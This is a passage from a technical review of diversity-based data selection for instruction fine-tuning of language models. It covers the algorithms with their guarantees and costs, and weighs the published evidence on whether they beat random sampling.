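This algorithm appeared in the NovelSum study as K-Center-Greedy.

1. Start with any example.
2. For every example in the pool, record the distance to the nearest selected example.
3. Add the example with the largest recorded distance.
4. Update the records and repeat step 3 until the budget runs out.

Each addition requires computing $N$ new distances, so the total is $Nb$, or about 4 billion for the sizes above. In the small pool, the algorithm starts from 0, adds the request at 10, and selects none of the five at 4.

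The aim is to minimise the covering radius, which is the largest distance from any pool example to its nearest selected one. Finding the best subset is NP-hard, but greedy selection gives a radius $r$ at most twice the smallest possible. This is because the $b$ selected examples and the pool example farthest from them are all at least $r$ apart. The best subset has only $b$ members, so two of these $b+1$ examples must share a nearest member. That member is within the optimal radius of both, so $r$ is at most twice that radius.

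The last step relies on the triangle inequality, which cosine distance violates. Equilbey (2026), in *Does coverage explain core-set active learning?*, points out that $\sqrt{2(1-\cos)}$ satisfies the inequality and gives the same selection. The factor of two therefore holds for that distance and becomes four for cosine distance.

In the small pool, choosing 0 and 10 gives a radius of 4, the smallest possible with two requests, while choosing 0 and 4 gives a radius of 6, so a better algorithm for the same problem would not help. In *Active Learning for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Sener and Savarese (2017) changed the problem by letting one example in 10,000 go uncovered. If one request in the small pool may go uncovered, the best choice is 0 and 4. Solving their version for 5,000 images took six minutes, compared with less than two for the greedy algorithm.

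### Admission by a similarity threshold

A simpler method goes through the pool in a fixed order and accepts an example only if it is not too similar to any already accepted. DEITA, the method in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), puts the most complex and highest-quality examples first, so that the best version of a repeated request is kept. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (Han and Huang, 2026) bases the order on how much easier an example makes related requests for the model when it is included in the prompt as a demonstration. If the similarity threshold rejects few examples, this selection method needs only about $b^2/2$ distances, or 50 million. It never needs more than $Nb$.

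The threshold ensures a minimum distance between selected examples, but the method can leave parts of the pool uncovered because it stops as soon as the budget is full. With random order and a minimum distance of 3, it picks 0 and 4 from the small pool 76 per cent of the time and includes the outlier the rest of the time.

A suitable threshold also depends on the embedding model. The documentation for Argilla's *DeitaFiltering*, an implementation of DEITA's filter, gives a default of 0.9 for the minimum cosine distance to the nearest neighbour. In the NovelSum study, even the average distance between two random examples was well below 0.9 with both embedding models. As a minimum distance, the default would reject almost all of that data, so it makes more sense as a maximum similarity.

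### Greedy facility location

Greedy facility location repeatedly adds the example that most reduces the summed distance from each example in the pool to its nearest selected example. The QDIT method in *Data Diversity Matters for Robust Instruction Tuning* (Bukharin, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses the equivalent form that maximises summed similarity.

The algorithm first selects 4 from the small pool because this leaves a total distance of 26, compared with 30 for 0 and 80 for 10. It then adds 0, which reduces the total to 6, rather than the outlier, 10, which would reduce it only to 20.

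An outlier can still be selected if it is far enough away. If the last request were at 25 instead of 10, it would be 21 away from the first choice, at 4, while the distances from the five requests at 0 would total 20. The algorithm would then select 4 and 25. Cosine distance between embeddings never exceeds 2, so a single outlier can't outweigh a large group that is reasonably far from the selection.

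### Diminishing returns and the greedy guarantee

Facility location is submodular, which means that it has diminishing returns. If $F(S)$ is the summed similarity of the pool to the selection $S$, then for any selection $A$ contained in a larger selection $B$, and any example $x$ outside both,

$$F(A \cup \{x\}) - F(A) \;\ge\; F(B \cup \{x\}) - F(B)$$

If similarity in the small pool is 10 minus distance, selecting 0 first adds 80 to the score. Selecting it after 4 adds only 20, because 4 already represents much of the pool.

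For such functions the greedy algorithm always reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or 63 per cent, of the best possible score. *SPICE* (2026), a paper on data selection, sets out the standard proof:

1. Compare the current selection with the best subset of size $b$, and call the difference between their scores the gap.
2. Adding all members of the best subset to the current selection would close the gap.
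3. Because of diminishing returns, their separate gains add up to at least the gap, so at least one member would close $1/b$ of it.
4. The greedy choice gains at least as much as that member would, so each step leaves at most $1 - 1/b$ of the gap.
5. After $b$ steps, at most $(1-1/b)^b$ of the gap remains, which is always less than $1/e$.

The guarantee requires that the empty set scores 0, that adding an example never lowers the score, and that the only constraint is on the number of examples. According to *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), facility location qualifies only if no similarity is negative. Cosine similarity can be negative, so a developer has to shift it or replace negative values with 0.

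Extra constraints can invalidate the guarantee. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026), which uses a similar objective to choose where to steer a model, lists additional exclusions, early stopping and items that take up unequal shares of the budget. The last is common in data selection, because long examples use more of a token budget than short ones.

Many diversity scores do not meet the conditions for the 63 per cent guarantee on greedy selection. Summed pairwise distance and NovelSum both give 0 to a single example and a positive score to two different ones, so the second example adds more than the first. Yang and colleagues' NovelSelect maximises NovelSum greedily, but without this guarantee.

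Even where the guarantee applies, it is weak. In the NovelSum study, a random sample of 10,000 had a summed similarity of 299,000. No subset could score above 396,000, the size of the pool, so greedy selection is guaranteed no more than 250,000, which is 63 per cent of that limit and less than the random sample scored. Greedy algorithms usually do much better than their guarantees. *Every Batch Is Its Own Validation Set* (2026) tested one on a related objective, in cases small enough to check every subset. The algorithm averaged 99.99 per cent of the optimum, although the guarantee for that objective was only 7 per cent.

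### Making facility location affordable

A direct implementation compares every candidate with the whole pool at every step. If the program stores each pool example's best similarity so far, the total is $N^2 b$ comparisons, about 1.6 quadrillion here. Bukharin and colleagues give a much higher estimate of $N^3$ operations per step, but they still select data quickly by using GPUs and two shortcuts.

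Lazy greedy relies on gains never increasing as the subset grows. It sorts the candidates by their last known gain and recomputes the gain of the first. If its updated gain is still the highest on the list, no other candidate can have a larger one, so the algorithm picks it without recomputing the rest. Apart from ties, it selects the same subset as the full search.

Stochastic greedy considers only a random sample of $(N/b)\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ candidates at each step. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 180 candidates instead of 396,000. The guarantee falls by just $\varepsilon$, but it then holds only on average. Once they had the embeddings and quality scores, Bukharin and colleagues selected 10,000 examples in nine minutes on one GPU. Training on those examples took 48 minutes on eight GPUs.

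### Sampling from clusters

Cluster sampling divides the pool with k-means and takes a quota from each cluster. With $C$ clusters, each round of k-means needs $NC$ distances.

The quotas matter more than the clustering algorithm. If 100 questions are selected from a pool of 900 cooking questions and 100 chess questions, equal quotas give 50 of each, while proportional quotas give 90 and 10. Proportional quotas mainly protect against an unlucky random sample. Bukharin and colleagues object to equal quotas because some clusters may consist largely of poor examples, and equal quotas would still include them.

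The best division of the small pool into two clusters groups the outlier with the five requests at 4. Picking one item at random from each cluster then gives 0 and 4 five times out of six.

### Determinantal point processes

A determinantal point process draws subsets with probability proportional to their determinants, so exact copies never appear together and near-copies rarely do. A variant, the k-DPP, fixes the number of examples. With Gaussian similarity and $\sigma = 4$, it picks 0 and 4 from the small pool 63 per cent of the time and includes the outlier the other 37 per cent. Taking the pair with the largest determinant instead would give 0 and 10, as farthest point first does.

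Exact sampling takes time proportional to $N^3$. *OnceSelect* (Dong, Pu and colleagues, 2026), a method for instructions that come with images, samples within clusters and splits each cluster's candidates into random blocks of at most 128. For 10,000 candidates, splitting reduces the work about 6,000-fold. It also stops the number of embedding dimensions from limiting the size of the whole subset. However, near-copies in different blocks no longer exclude each other.

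Dong and colleagues also replace cosine similarity with $(1+\cos)/2$. Opposite vectors then have a similarity of 0, so they no longer count as duplicates.

### Coverage of learned concepts

A second example with the same tag adds nothing to tag coverage. In *H-MSAE*, Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026) instead let each further example of a concept add to the score, but by less than the one before. They learn the concepts from embeddings, so they don't need a language model to write tags.

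1. A fixed language model embeds every conversation in the pool.
2. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild each embedding from a few concepts in a dictionary of 16,384. The selection uses at most 64 active concepts per example.
3. The dictionary has three levels of detail. The method links each fine concept to the broader ones that tend to be active in the same examples, and passes part of its activation up to them.
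4. For each concept, the method adds up the activations of the selected examples and applies a function such as the square root. The weighted sum of the results is the score.
5. Stochastic greedy selects the examples that raise the score most, with a quota for each range of text lengths.

Because the score takes the square root of each concept's total activation, the first full activation of a concept adds 1, the second 0.41 and the third 0.32. A second bread recipe therefore adds less to the score (0.41) than an example that half-activates an unused chess concept ($\sqrt{0.5} \approx 0.71$). The score is submodular, but Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the usual guarantee for submodular scores may not hold when selection uses length quotas.

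The table compares the methods on the small pool and shows how much computation each would need for a pool of 396,000 and a budget of 10,000. For concept coverage, each position in the small pool counts as a separate concept.

| Method | Choice from the small pool | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0 and 4 in 45% of draws | almost none |
| Farthest point first | 0 and 10 | 4 billion distances |
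| Threshold, random order | 0 and 4 in 76% of runs | 50 million to 4 billion distances |
| Greedy facility location | 4 and 0 | 1.6 quadrillion comparisons, or 720 billion with stochastic greedy |
| Equal quotas from two clusters | 0 and 4 in 83% of runs | 396 million distances per round, for 1,000 clusters |
| k-DPP | 0 and 4 in 63% of draws | about 60 quadrillion steps without blocks |
| Concept coverage | any two different positions | about 350 million activations with stochastic greedy |

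Preparing the data can take far longer than selecting from it. Cui and colleagues took 7 hours and 22 minutes to choose 50,000 examples from a pool of 939,000. Embedding and quality scoring took up almost all of that time, while the greedy selection took only 29 seconds. Generating tags for #InsTag took more than 28 hours.

### The covering-radius argument

Sener and Savarese provided a theoretical reason to minimise the covering radius. They were working on active learning, in which a developer chooses the unlabelled examples that people should label. They wanted a model trained on the selected examples to have a similar loss on the whole pool. Their theorem states that, with probability at least $1-\gamma$,

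$$\left|\,\text{loss on pool} - \text{loss on selection}\,\right| \;\le\; \delta\,(\lambda^{\ell} + \lambda^{\eta} L C) + \sqrt{\frac{L^2 \ln(1/\gamma)}{2N}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the covering radius, $L$ is the largest possible loss and $C$ is the number of classes. The constants $\lambda^{\ell}$ and $\lambda^{\eta}$ limit how fast the loss and the probability of each class can change with distance.

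The proof compares each pool example with a selected one at most $\delta$ away, on which the model has zero loss. Moving to the pool example can raise the loss by at most $\lambda^{\ell}\delta$. The probability of each class can also change by at most $\lambda^{\eta}\delta$, which adds at most $L$ times that change to the expected loss for each class. The last term accounts for chance in the labels and shrinks as the pool grows. Only $\delta$ depends directly on the selection, so the theorem appears to support farthest point first, although each of its premises is doubtful, especially for language models.

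**Smooth loss.** Sener and Savarese prove that a convolutional network's loss is smooth, but the constant that bounds how fast it changes can be very large. It is $\frac{\sqrt{C-1}}{C}\alpha^{k}$ for a network with $k$ layers and $C$ classes, where $\alpha$ is the largest total weight entering any neuron. With ten classes, 16 layers and $\alpha = 2$, it is about 20,000. They note that shrinking the weights can make $\alpha$ as small as you like without changing the predicted labels. But this also flattens the predicted probabilities, so the loss on the selected examples would no longer be near zero. Their proof also covers a different loss from the cross-entropy they trained with. The right answer must also vary smoothly with the input, and with text it often doesn't. "Is 91 prime?" and "Is 97 prime?" probably have very similar embeddings but have opposite answers.

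**Zero training error.** Equilbey shows that the proof requires zero loss for every label that the selected example could have had, not only the observed one. An instruction usually has many acceptable responses, and a model can't give each of them a probability of 1.

**Useful distances.** Halving the covering radius in $d$ dimensions takes roughly $2^d$ times as many examples, or about 1,000 times as many in ten dimensions. Equilbey measured the effect on 2,000 images of handwritten digits. Without the factor $C$, the bound can be informative only if the radius is smaller than the smallest distance between images of different digits. Farthest point first had to select 89.5 per cent of the images to reach such a radius. With the factor $C$, it would have to select the whole pool.

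**Clean labels.** The bound can fail when labels are noisy. Suppose every label is a coin toss, and the model has seen only one label, which it predicts for every example. Its training loss is zero, and neither the label probabilities nor its predictions change with distance, so the bound is close to zero for a large pool even though the model is wrong on about half of it. In fine-tuning, the responses already exist when selection begins, and the isolated examples that farthest point first tends to select may well be the ones with errors.

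Equilbey repairs part of the argument by showing that, if the labels of the selected examples are certain, the loss on the pool is at most a weighted training loss plus a constant times the *mean* distance to the selection, plus the same chance term. This version needs neither zero training loss nor the factor $C$. It also favours facility location instead, because that algorithm minimises the mean distance. In Equilbey's experiments on the digit images, farthest point first left a larger mean distance than random sampling because it used up its selections on isolated images. The improved bound was still too loose to be informative on any of the image data, and a smaller radius did not consistently mean a smaller gap between the two losses.

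### Adding quality

All these algorithms need a safeguard against selecting examples that are unusual because they are bad. Developers account for quality in several ways, which can lead to different choices. Suppose candidate A would add 10 to the diversity score and has a quality score of 1, while candidate B would add 4 and has a quality score of 3. Adding the two numbers with equal weights ranks A first, by 11 to 7, but multiplying them ranks B first, by 12 to 10. A filter that requires a quality score of at least 2 removes A before selection starts.

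QDIT uses a weighted sum. At each step it adds the example with the highest value of

$$(1-\alpha)\,\bigl[F(S \cup \{x\}) - F(S)\bigr] + \alpha\, q(x)$$

where $q(x)$ is the quality score and $F$ is facility location as a summed similarity. Bukharin and colleagues mostly set $\alpha$ to 0.7. The greedy guarantee still holds if no quality score is negative, because adding a fixed bonus for each example preserves diminishing returns.

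The first term changes scale during selection. In the NovelSum study, a single example had a summed similarity of 125,000, while the other 9,999 in a random sample added about 17 each on average. A rating from 1 to 5 would therefore hardly affect the first choice but could dominate the last ones. Unless a developer rescales the terms, the same $\alpha$ can balance them very differently in different pools.

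Multiplication avoids this, because rescaling all the quality scores does not change the order. A k-DPP with quality weights $w_i$ selects $S$ with probability proportional to $\det K_S \prod_{i \in S} w_i$, where $K_S$ is the similarity matrix of the selected examples. Dong and colleagues give the largest weights to examples that are hard for a small classifier to assign to a cluster, so their weights are closer to measuring difficulty than quality. H-MSAE multiplies each example's activations by a quality weight before applying the diminishing returns. A poor example therefore adds less to the score and leaves more to be gained from a better example of the same concept.

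Filtering beforehand is the simplest approach, but it is the most likely to exclude rare subjects. DEITA's ordering is less likely to exclude them, because DEITA can still select a low-scoring example if it reaches that example before the subset is full.

Every approach depends on the scorer. Liu and colleagues found that ChatGPT gave most examples similar scores when it rated them separately, so they had it rank six versions of the same example side by side. They then trained a smaller model on the rankings to score quality. Cui and colleagues found that this scorer favours short examples, so H-MSAE needs length quotas.

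### Using the model's own responses to the data

Some recent methods replace general-purpose text embeddings with information about how a language model processes each instruction. *MADS* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) runs every instruction through a 3-billion-parameter model and records which neurons respond strongly.

1. For each token and layer, they list the neurons with an activation above 1, strongest first. Only about 0.3 per cent of activations are that high. The list serves as a tag.
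2. They keep the tags from five of the 28 layers, mostly where the share of strongly active neurons peaks, and discard rare tags.
3. For every remaining combination of a tag and its highest activation value, they select the instruction that has the most different tags.

The selection covers every remaining pattern and needs only one pass through the model and no gradients. Bai and colleagues found that instructions from the same field share more tags than instructions from different fields. But two lists that differ in a single neuron count as different tags, so the method measures variety but not disparity. An instruction's tags include those of all its tokens, so choosing the instruction with the most tags probably favours long ones.

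*Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that looks at what the model would answer. For each instruction, the model generates five answers with a high degree of randomness. The method embeds the answers using the model's last four layers and scales each vector to length 1. It then computes two quantities:

- The spread is one minus the squared length of the average vector.
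- The shape is the share of the variation that lies outside its main direction.

The standard score weights the spread at 0.6 and the shape at 0.4. Five identical answers score 0. If three answers agree and the other two share an unrelated answer, the spread is 0.48, but all the variation lies along one line, so the shape is 0 and the score is 0.29. Five mutually unrelated answers have a spread of 0.8 and a shape of 0.75, and score 0.78.

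This score is for a single instruction, so it can't measure the diversity of a set, and two copies of the same instruction could both score highly. The variety in the selected set comes from clustering, an older technique. K-means divides the instructions into 1,000 clusters, and the method takes the highest-scoring instructions from each in proportion to the cluster's size. The score is closer to a measure of the model's uncertainty, and it may also be high for requests that allow many good answers, such as a request for a poem. It also takes much more computation than an embedding, because a pool of 52,000 instructions requires 260,000 answers of up to 180 tokens each.

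## Whether diverse selection beats simpler choices in fine-tuning

A developer choosing 10,000 examples for fine-tuning could draw them at random or take them from one or two good sources. The developer could also make many passes over a much smaller set. Diverse selection is worth the extra work only if it produces better models than these simpler methods.

### Random samples from very large pools

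Researchers first tested most selection methods on pools of at most a few hundred thousand examples, often from a single source. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (Xia, Yu and colleagues, 2024) reran six methods on two larger pools. The first, OpenHermes 2.5, has over a million examples from 16 sources. The second, an English subset of WildChat, has 440,000 conversations between people and ChatGPT.

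Two of the methods aim for diversity. DiverseEvol selects the examples farthest from those it already has, and retrains the model between rounds to update the embeddings. ZIP looks for the set of texts that compresses least. The other four methods score each example on its own:

- LESS measures how well an example's gradient matches the gradients of a reference set.
- IFD measures how little the instruction helps the model to predict the response.
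- SelectIT uses the model's own ratings.
- The cross-entropy method uses the model's loss on the example.

The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2-7B and Llama3-8B on 10,000 examples chosen by each method. They also drew five random samples of the same size from each pool. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between each method's average score on five benchmarks and the mean for the random samples.

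| Selection | OpenHermes, Qwen2 | OpenHermes, Llama3 | WildChat, Qwen2 | WildChat, Llama3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiverseEvol (diversity) | +1.47 | +0.45 | +0.54 | -1.29 |
| ZIP (diversity) | +0.65 | -0.11 | +1.34 | +1.24 |
| LESS | -2.61 | -2.21 | -5.35 | +0.17 |
| IFD | -2.98 | -4.31 | -1.73 | -0.27 |
| SelectIT | -0.12 | -1.21 | -0.44 | -2.20 |
| Cross-entropy | -4.09 | -5.41 | +1.23 | +0.75 |
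| Worst and best random sample | -1.07, +1.15 | -1.36, +1.01 | -0.64, +0.39 | -0.56, +1.00 |

The six methods beat the mean score for random selection by more than one point in only four of 24 results. Xia and colleagues conclude that random selection is the best option for pools of this size, especially as the alternatives can be very slow, with DiverseEvol taking five to seven days on eight GPUs.

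The two diversity methods did better than this conclusion suggests. They averaged about half a point above random, while the other four methods averaged almost two points below. In four of their eight results, they beat all five random samples. If they were no better than random, each result would have a one-in-six chance of beating all five, so we would expect one or two such results. DiverseEvol's only clear failure, with Llama3 on WildChat, comes from a single benchmark, HumanEval. The model trained on its selection solved 33 per cent of the programming problems, compared with an average of 49 per cent for models trained on the random samples.

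Xia and colleagues report that no method was significantly better than random selection, but their test could hardly have detected an improvement. They pooled each method's scores across benchmarks and compared them with the pooled random scores, without matching benchmark to benchmark. Scores range from about 35 to over 80 per cent across benchmarks, and this variation hides differences of a few points between methods. With Qwen2 on OpenHermes, a method that beat the random mean by five points on every benchmark would still have had a p-value of about 0.15, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

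They also tested a weakened form of DiverseEvol. Their implementation would have needed more than a terabyte of memory to add examples one at a time, so they added each round's examples all at once. Two near-copies in a remote part of the pool could then both be selected, because each was far from the existing set. They could have avoided the memory problem, since the algorithm only has to store one distance per example in the pool.

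A further experiment added diversity to the four other methods by taking the highest-scoring examples from each k-means cluster of OpenHermes instead of from the whole pool. Six of the eight results improved, and the average gain across all eight was 1.4 points, but all eight remained below the mean for random selection. Xia and colleagues infer from the gains that diversity matters more than quality. However, clustering seems mainly to have offset the harm from selecting by score, because it brought the selection closer to the pool's own mix of subjects, which a random sample already has.

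Selecting by length within clusters improved Llama3 more than either diversity method did, putting it 3.2 points above random selection on OpenHermes and 2.2 points above on WildChat. With the same method, Qwen2 gained almost nothing on OpenHermes and lost slightly on WildChat.

### Smaller pools and the cost of selection

Selection methods do not reliably beat random sampling in smaller pools either. Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Chasing Random*, fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples from four pools of 15,000 to 196,000. They compared random samples with DEITA, IFD, ratings by GPT-3.5 and a rule that takes the longest responses. Only DEITA consistently beat random samples, and only on AlpacaEval. Results at one budget did not reliably predict results at another. On the Dolly pool, IFD was the best method for selecting 5,000 examples and the worst for 10,000.

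The ranking also depended on the benchmark. Random samples produced the worst models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, but were competitive on the average of seven such tests. Results on AlpacaEval correlated little with those on IFEval, which checks whether responses meet verifiable requirements. At the largest budget, higher scores on one tended to accompany lower scores on the other. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can recognise the response that follows an instruction, training on the entire pool beat every subset.

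These results are weak evidence about diversity in particular, because DEITA was the only one of the four methods that compared each new example with all those already selected, and it also rates quality and complexity. The methods evidently find useful examples, but an ordinary random sample may contain enough of them too. When Diddee and Ippolito drew another set of random samples, using only examples that no method had chosen, these produced the worst models in most of their evaluations.

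Selection can also cost more than it saves. The table gives Diddee and Ippolito's estimates of computer rental costs for selecting data and for training on the whole pool.

| Pool | Selection with IFD | Selection with DEITA | Training on the whole pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evol, 196,000 examples | $427 | $130 | $216 |
| FLAN, 88,000 examples | $188 | $57 | $29 |
| Alpaca, 52,000 examples | $111 | $34 | $16 |
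| Dolly, 15,000 examples | $32 | $10 | $5 |

In all but one case, skipping selection and training on all the data would have taken less compute. Selecting fewer examples barely reduces the compute needed for selection, because the methods have to score the whole pool first. Selection would compare better if a developer were training a larger model or using the same selected data for several models.

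### Studies that report gains

NovelSelect, which greedily maximises NovelSum, has some of the best results among methods that select for diversity without a quality score. Yang and colleagues used it to select 10,000 of their 396,000 examples and fine-tuned LLaMA-3-8B on them. The model scored 6.47 on MT-bench and 78.1 per cent on AlpacaEval, compared with 6.18 and 75.5 per cent for random samples. On their combined scale, NovelSelect beat random selection by 0.35, while the best older method beat it by 0.12.

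The gain is plausible but uncertain. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the paper does not report how much the runs varied. AlpacaEval contains 805 requests, so a win rate of about 75 per cent has a standard error of around 1.5 points from the choice of requests alone. Yang and colleagues also tested NovelSelect with the same model, pool and benchmarks they had used to examine NovelSum's settings. They did not test it with Qwen, where all four older methods in their main comparison had beaten random samples.

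QDIT's result in the same study was much closer to that of random selection. Selecting data by facility location, a measure of coverage, without a quality score gave 6.21 on MT-bench and 75.9 per cent on AlpacaEval, so coverage alone made almost no difference.

QDIT normally combines coverage with quality, and it did better in experiments by Cui and colleagues. They selected 50,000 of the 939,000 examples in Tulu 3, a public fine-tuning collection, and fine-tuned six models. Their final score is the mean of two averages, one over six benchmarks with objective answers and one over three benchmarks on which a language model judges the responses. The table shows each method's lead over a random sample. MIG spreads its choices over a graph of related tags and also uses quality scores.

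| Method | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H-MSAE | +2.98 | +2.64 | +4.28 | +3.35 | +1.52 | +2.15 |
| MIG | +1.99 | +1.85 | +3.30 | +1.40 | +0.48 | +2.08 |
| QDIT | +1.69 | +1.30 | +3.06 | +1.65 | +1.25 | +1.18 |
| IFD | +1.01 | +1.08 | +2.85 | +1.94 | +1.00 | -0.71 |
| #InsTag | +0.47 | +1.52 | +1.49 | +0.98 | -0.44 | +0.36 |
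| DEITA | +0.77 | -0.36 | +0.39 | +0.25 | -0.10 | -0.75 |
| ZIP | -0.31 | -1.31 | -6.03 | -4.51 | -1.74 | -2.92 |

H-MSAE, MIG and QDIT beat the random sample with every model. Their leads with Qwen3-8B are probably exaggerated, because the random sample did unusually badly on two benchmarks. It scored 70 per cent on GSM8K and 67 on MMLU, where the other methods averaged 84 and 78. If it had matched those averages, its final score would have been about two points higher and H-MSAE's lead would have been half as large.

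The answer-divergence method of Li and colleagues, which favours instructions that lead a model to give very different answers, also beat random samples in all six of their main settings, by 2.3 to 6.5 points. They selected 10,000 examples from pools of 52,000 to 100,000 and averaged five runs. However, for LLaMA3-8B on the Alpaca pool, only the standard 1,000 clusters gave a clear lead among the numbers they tried. The average score was 50.9 with 1,000 clusters, but 45.2 with 200, 46.2 with 500 and 45.9 with 2,000, compared with 46.1 for a random sample. If they chose 1,000 because it did best on these benchmarks, the reported gain is partly a result of tuning.

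Even if the gain is real, it is not good evidence that diversity helps, because the method's score mainly reflects the model's uncertainty and its cluster quotas only match each cluster's share of the pool.

### How much of the gain comes from diversity

H-MSAE combines concept coverage with quality scores and length quotas, so any of the three could explain its lead over random selection. Cui and colleagues separated their effects with Qwen3-4B by adding the same length quotas to random selection and to selection by quality alone.

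| Selection | Final score |
|---|---|
| Random | 55.54 |
| Random with length quotas | 56.64 |
| Highest quality with length quotas | 58.14 |
| H-MSAE: quality, coverage and length quotas | 58.86 |

Length accounts for 1.1 points of the total 3.3-point gain, quality for 1.5 and coverage for 0.7. The first figure in the table comes from one run and the others from three. Those three runs varied enough (the standard deviation was 0.43 for selection by quality) that coverage's contribution could still be chance. The split also depends on the order in which components are added, and coverage might contribute more if quality were added last.

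One other result supports a separate benefit from coverage. Without quality scores, H-MSAE reached 60.54 on Qwen3-8B, compared with 61.61 for the full method and 57.33 for the random sample. However, that random sample is the one with the two unusually low scores, and part of the remaining gain is probably due to the length quotas.

Selecting for coverage can add little because the random sample was already varied. Cui and colleagues measured diversity by effective rank, which estimates how many directions the embeddings occupy.

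| Selection | Effective rank | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 156.1 | 3.85 |
| #InsTag | 154.1 | 4.05 |
| DEITA | 150.1 | 3.78 |
| MIG | 149.1 | 4.60 |
| H-MSAE | 158.2 | 4.99 |

H-MSAE's selection was only about 1 per cent more diverse than the random sample, as measured by effective rank. The other three methods were also designed to add variety, but their selections were less diverse than the random sample. MIG's selection had the lowest effective rank, yet it produced better models than random selection. Methods described as diversity-aware can therefore beat random selection without choosing more diverse data, at least by this measure.

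### Why the results disagree

The same method can succeed in one study and fail in another. ZIP did fairly well in Xia and colleagues' study and beat random selection in four of Li and colleagues' six settings, but it did worse than random selection with all six of Cui and colleagues' models. IFD, by contrast, scored below the average for random selection in all four of Xia and colleagues' settings but beat random selection with five of Cui and colleagues' six models. Differences in the data pool, the random baseline and the benchmarks could all contribute.

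The size of the pool limits how far a selection method can depart from random sampling. Any two sets of 10,000 examples from the 15,000 in Dolly share at least 5,000, so no method can differ much from a random sample. A method that selects 1 per cent of a million examples can fill its selection with the most extreme ones. This helps if the criterion is sound, but if it is flawed, a larger pool contains more examples that score well because of the flaw. On OpenHermes, for instance, IFD favoured very short instructions, with an average of 42 tokens.

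The benefit of diverse selection also depends on how redundant and imbalanced the pool is. If one kind of request makes up most of a pool, it will also make up most of a random sample, and a method that spreads its choices can reduce that imbalance. Both pools that Xia and colleagues used were broad, which may be why random samples did so well.

A single random sample is an unreliable baseline. The scores of Xia and colleagues' random samples had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 0.9 points, depending on the model and the pool. DiverseEvol's result for Qwen2 on OpenHermes is 2.5 points above the worst of the five random samples but only 0.3 above the best, so a paper that happened to draw only the worst one would have reported a substantial gain. Most of the leads in Cui and colleagues' comparison of six models are over one random sample, so any single lead of about a point is weak evidence.

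Which method does best can depend on the benchmark. With Llama-3.1-8B, H-MSAE beat the random sample by 4.6 points on benchmarks judged by a language model, but lost by 1.5 points on those with objective answers. QDIT showed the same pattern, and so did both methods with Mistral-7B. NovelSelect's results all come from tests judged by GPT-4. Diverse selection may improve a model's style or helpfulness more than its knowledge or reasoning. It may also simply produce responses that judges prefer.

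### Selecting for similarity to the target

*Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes RDS+, a method that beats random sampling by a wide margin at a large scale but does not select for diversity. RDS+ is a form of representation-based data similarity, and it requires a few dozen to a few hundred example questions and answers from the tasks the model should do well.

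1. The model that will be trained processes every pool example and every target example. RDS+ averages the vectors in its last layer over the tokens, giving more weight to later ones, and uses the result as an embedding.
2. It computes the cosine similarity between each pool example and each target example.
3. It goes through the target examples in turn, adding the most similar pool example that it has not yet used for that target example, until the budget is full.

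For several tasks at once, RDS+ takes turns between tasks in the same way, so every target task gets a share of the budget. This promotes coverage of the target rather than the pool. RDS+ would leave out any region of the pool that no target example resembles, however large or unusual the region was.

To test the method, Ivison and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on selections from the unfiltered collection behind Tulu 2, which has 5.8 million examples, and Llama 3.1 8B on selections from the unfiltered collection behind Tulu 3. The table gives average scores on seven tasks.

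| Selection | Tulu 2 pool, 326,000 selected | Tulu 3 pool, 939,000 selected |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.5 | 74.6 |
| Random, balanced between sources | 47.5 | 74.7 |
| The mixture that Tulu's developers chose | 49.5 | 73.3 |
| RDS+ with examples of the test tasks | 50.9 | 76.1 |
| RDS+ with questions from Arena Hard | 50.4 | 67.3 |

RDS+ beat both kinds of random sample on both pools. Unlike the diversity methods, it has the advantage of using examples in the same format as the tests. To remove this advantage, the researchers replaced those examples with questions from Arena Hard, a set of difficult user requests. RDS+ then did nearly as well on the Tulu 2 pool, but on the Tulu 3 pool it scored 7 points lower than a random sample, with especially large losses on two tests of reading and answering questions. Similarity to a target helps only if the target represents what the model will have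 to do. The most successful method in these experiments depends on knowing the target, while diverse selection is meant for cases where nobody knows it.

Comparing the two kinds of random sample gives a simple test of balance, one of Stirling's components of diversity. Drawing equal numbers from each source, as far as the sources allowed, raised the average score by 3 points on the Tulu 2 pool, which came mostly from FLAN and Open Orca. The gain was greatest on AlpacaEval, at 9.3 points, while the score on TydiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, fell by 4.6. On the Tulu 3 pool, balancing made no difference to the average. When a pool consists largely of one or two sources, balancing the sources takes little work and may improve results more than selecting by a diversity score.

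Most other methods got worse as the pool grew. When Ivison and colleagues selected 10,000 examples for each task, enlarging the pool from 200,000 to 5.8 million lowered IFD's average score from 38.7 to 35.8 but raised RDS+'s from 46.4 to 50.5. RDS+ had to process the whole pool, so it was more efficient than random selection only when selecting at least about 326,000 examples. Below that, a developer could have used the same compute to train on more random data.

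### The best few sources

A developer who cannot specify a target can still compare whole sources of data by training a small model on each, then keep the best. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) did this for reasoning data in *Open Thoughts*. They tested 27 sources of questions on programming, 21 on maths and 14 on science. For each source, they prepared 31,600 questions, repeating some if the source was too small, and had DeepSeek-R1 write the answers. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on each set.

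Models trained on questions from the best programming source averaged 27.5 per cent on programming benchmarks, while those trained on the worst averaged 7.0 per cent. For science, the averages ranged from 21.1 to 45.3 per cent. When the researchers mixed sources, taking questions from only the best one or two produced better models than taking them from the best eight or 16.

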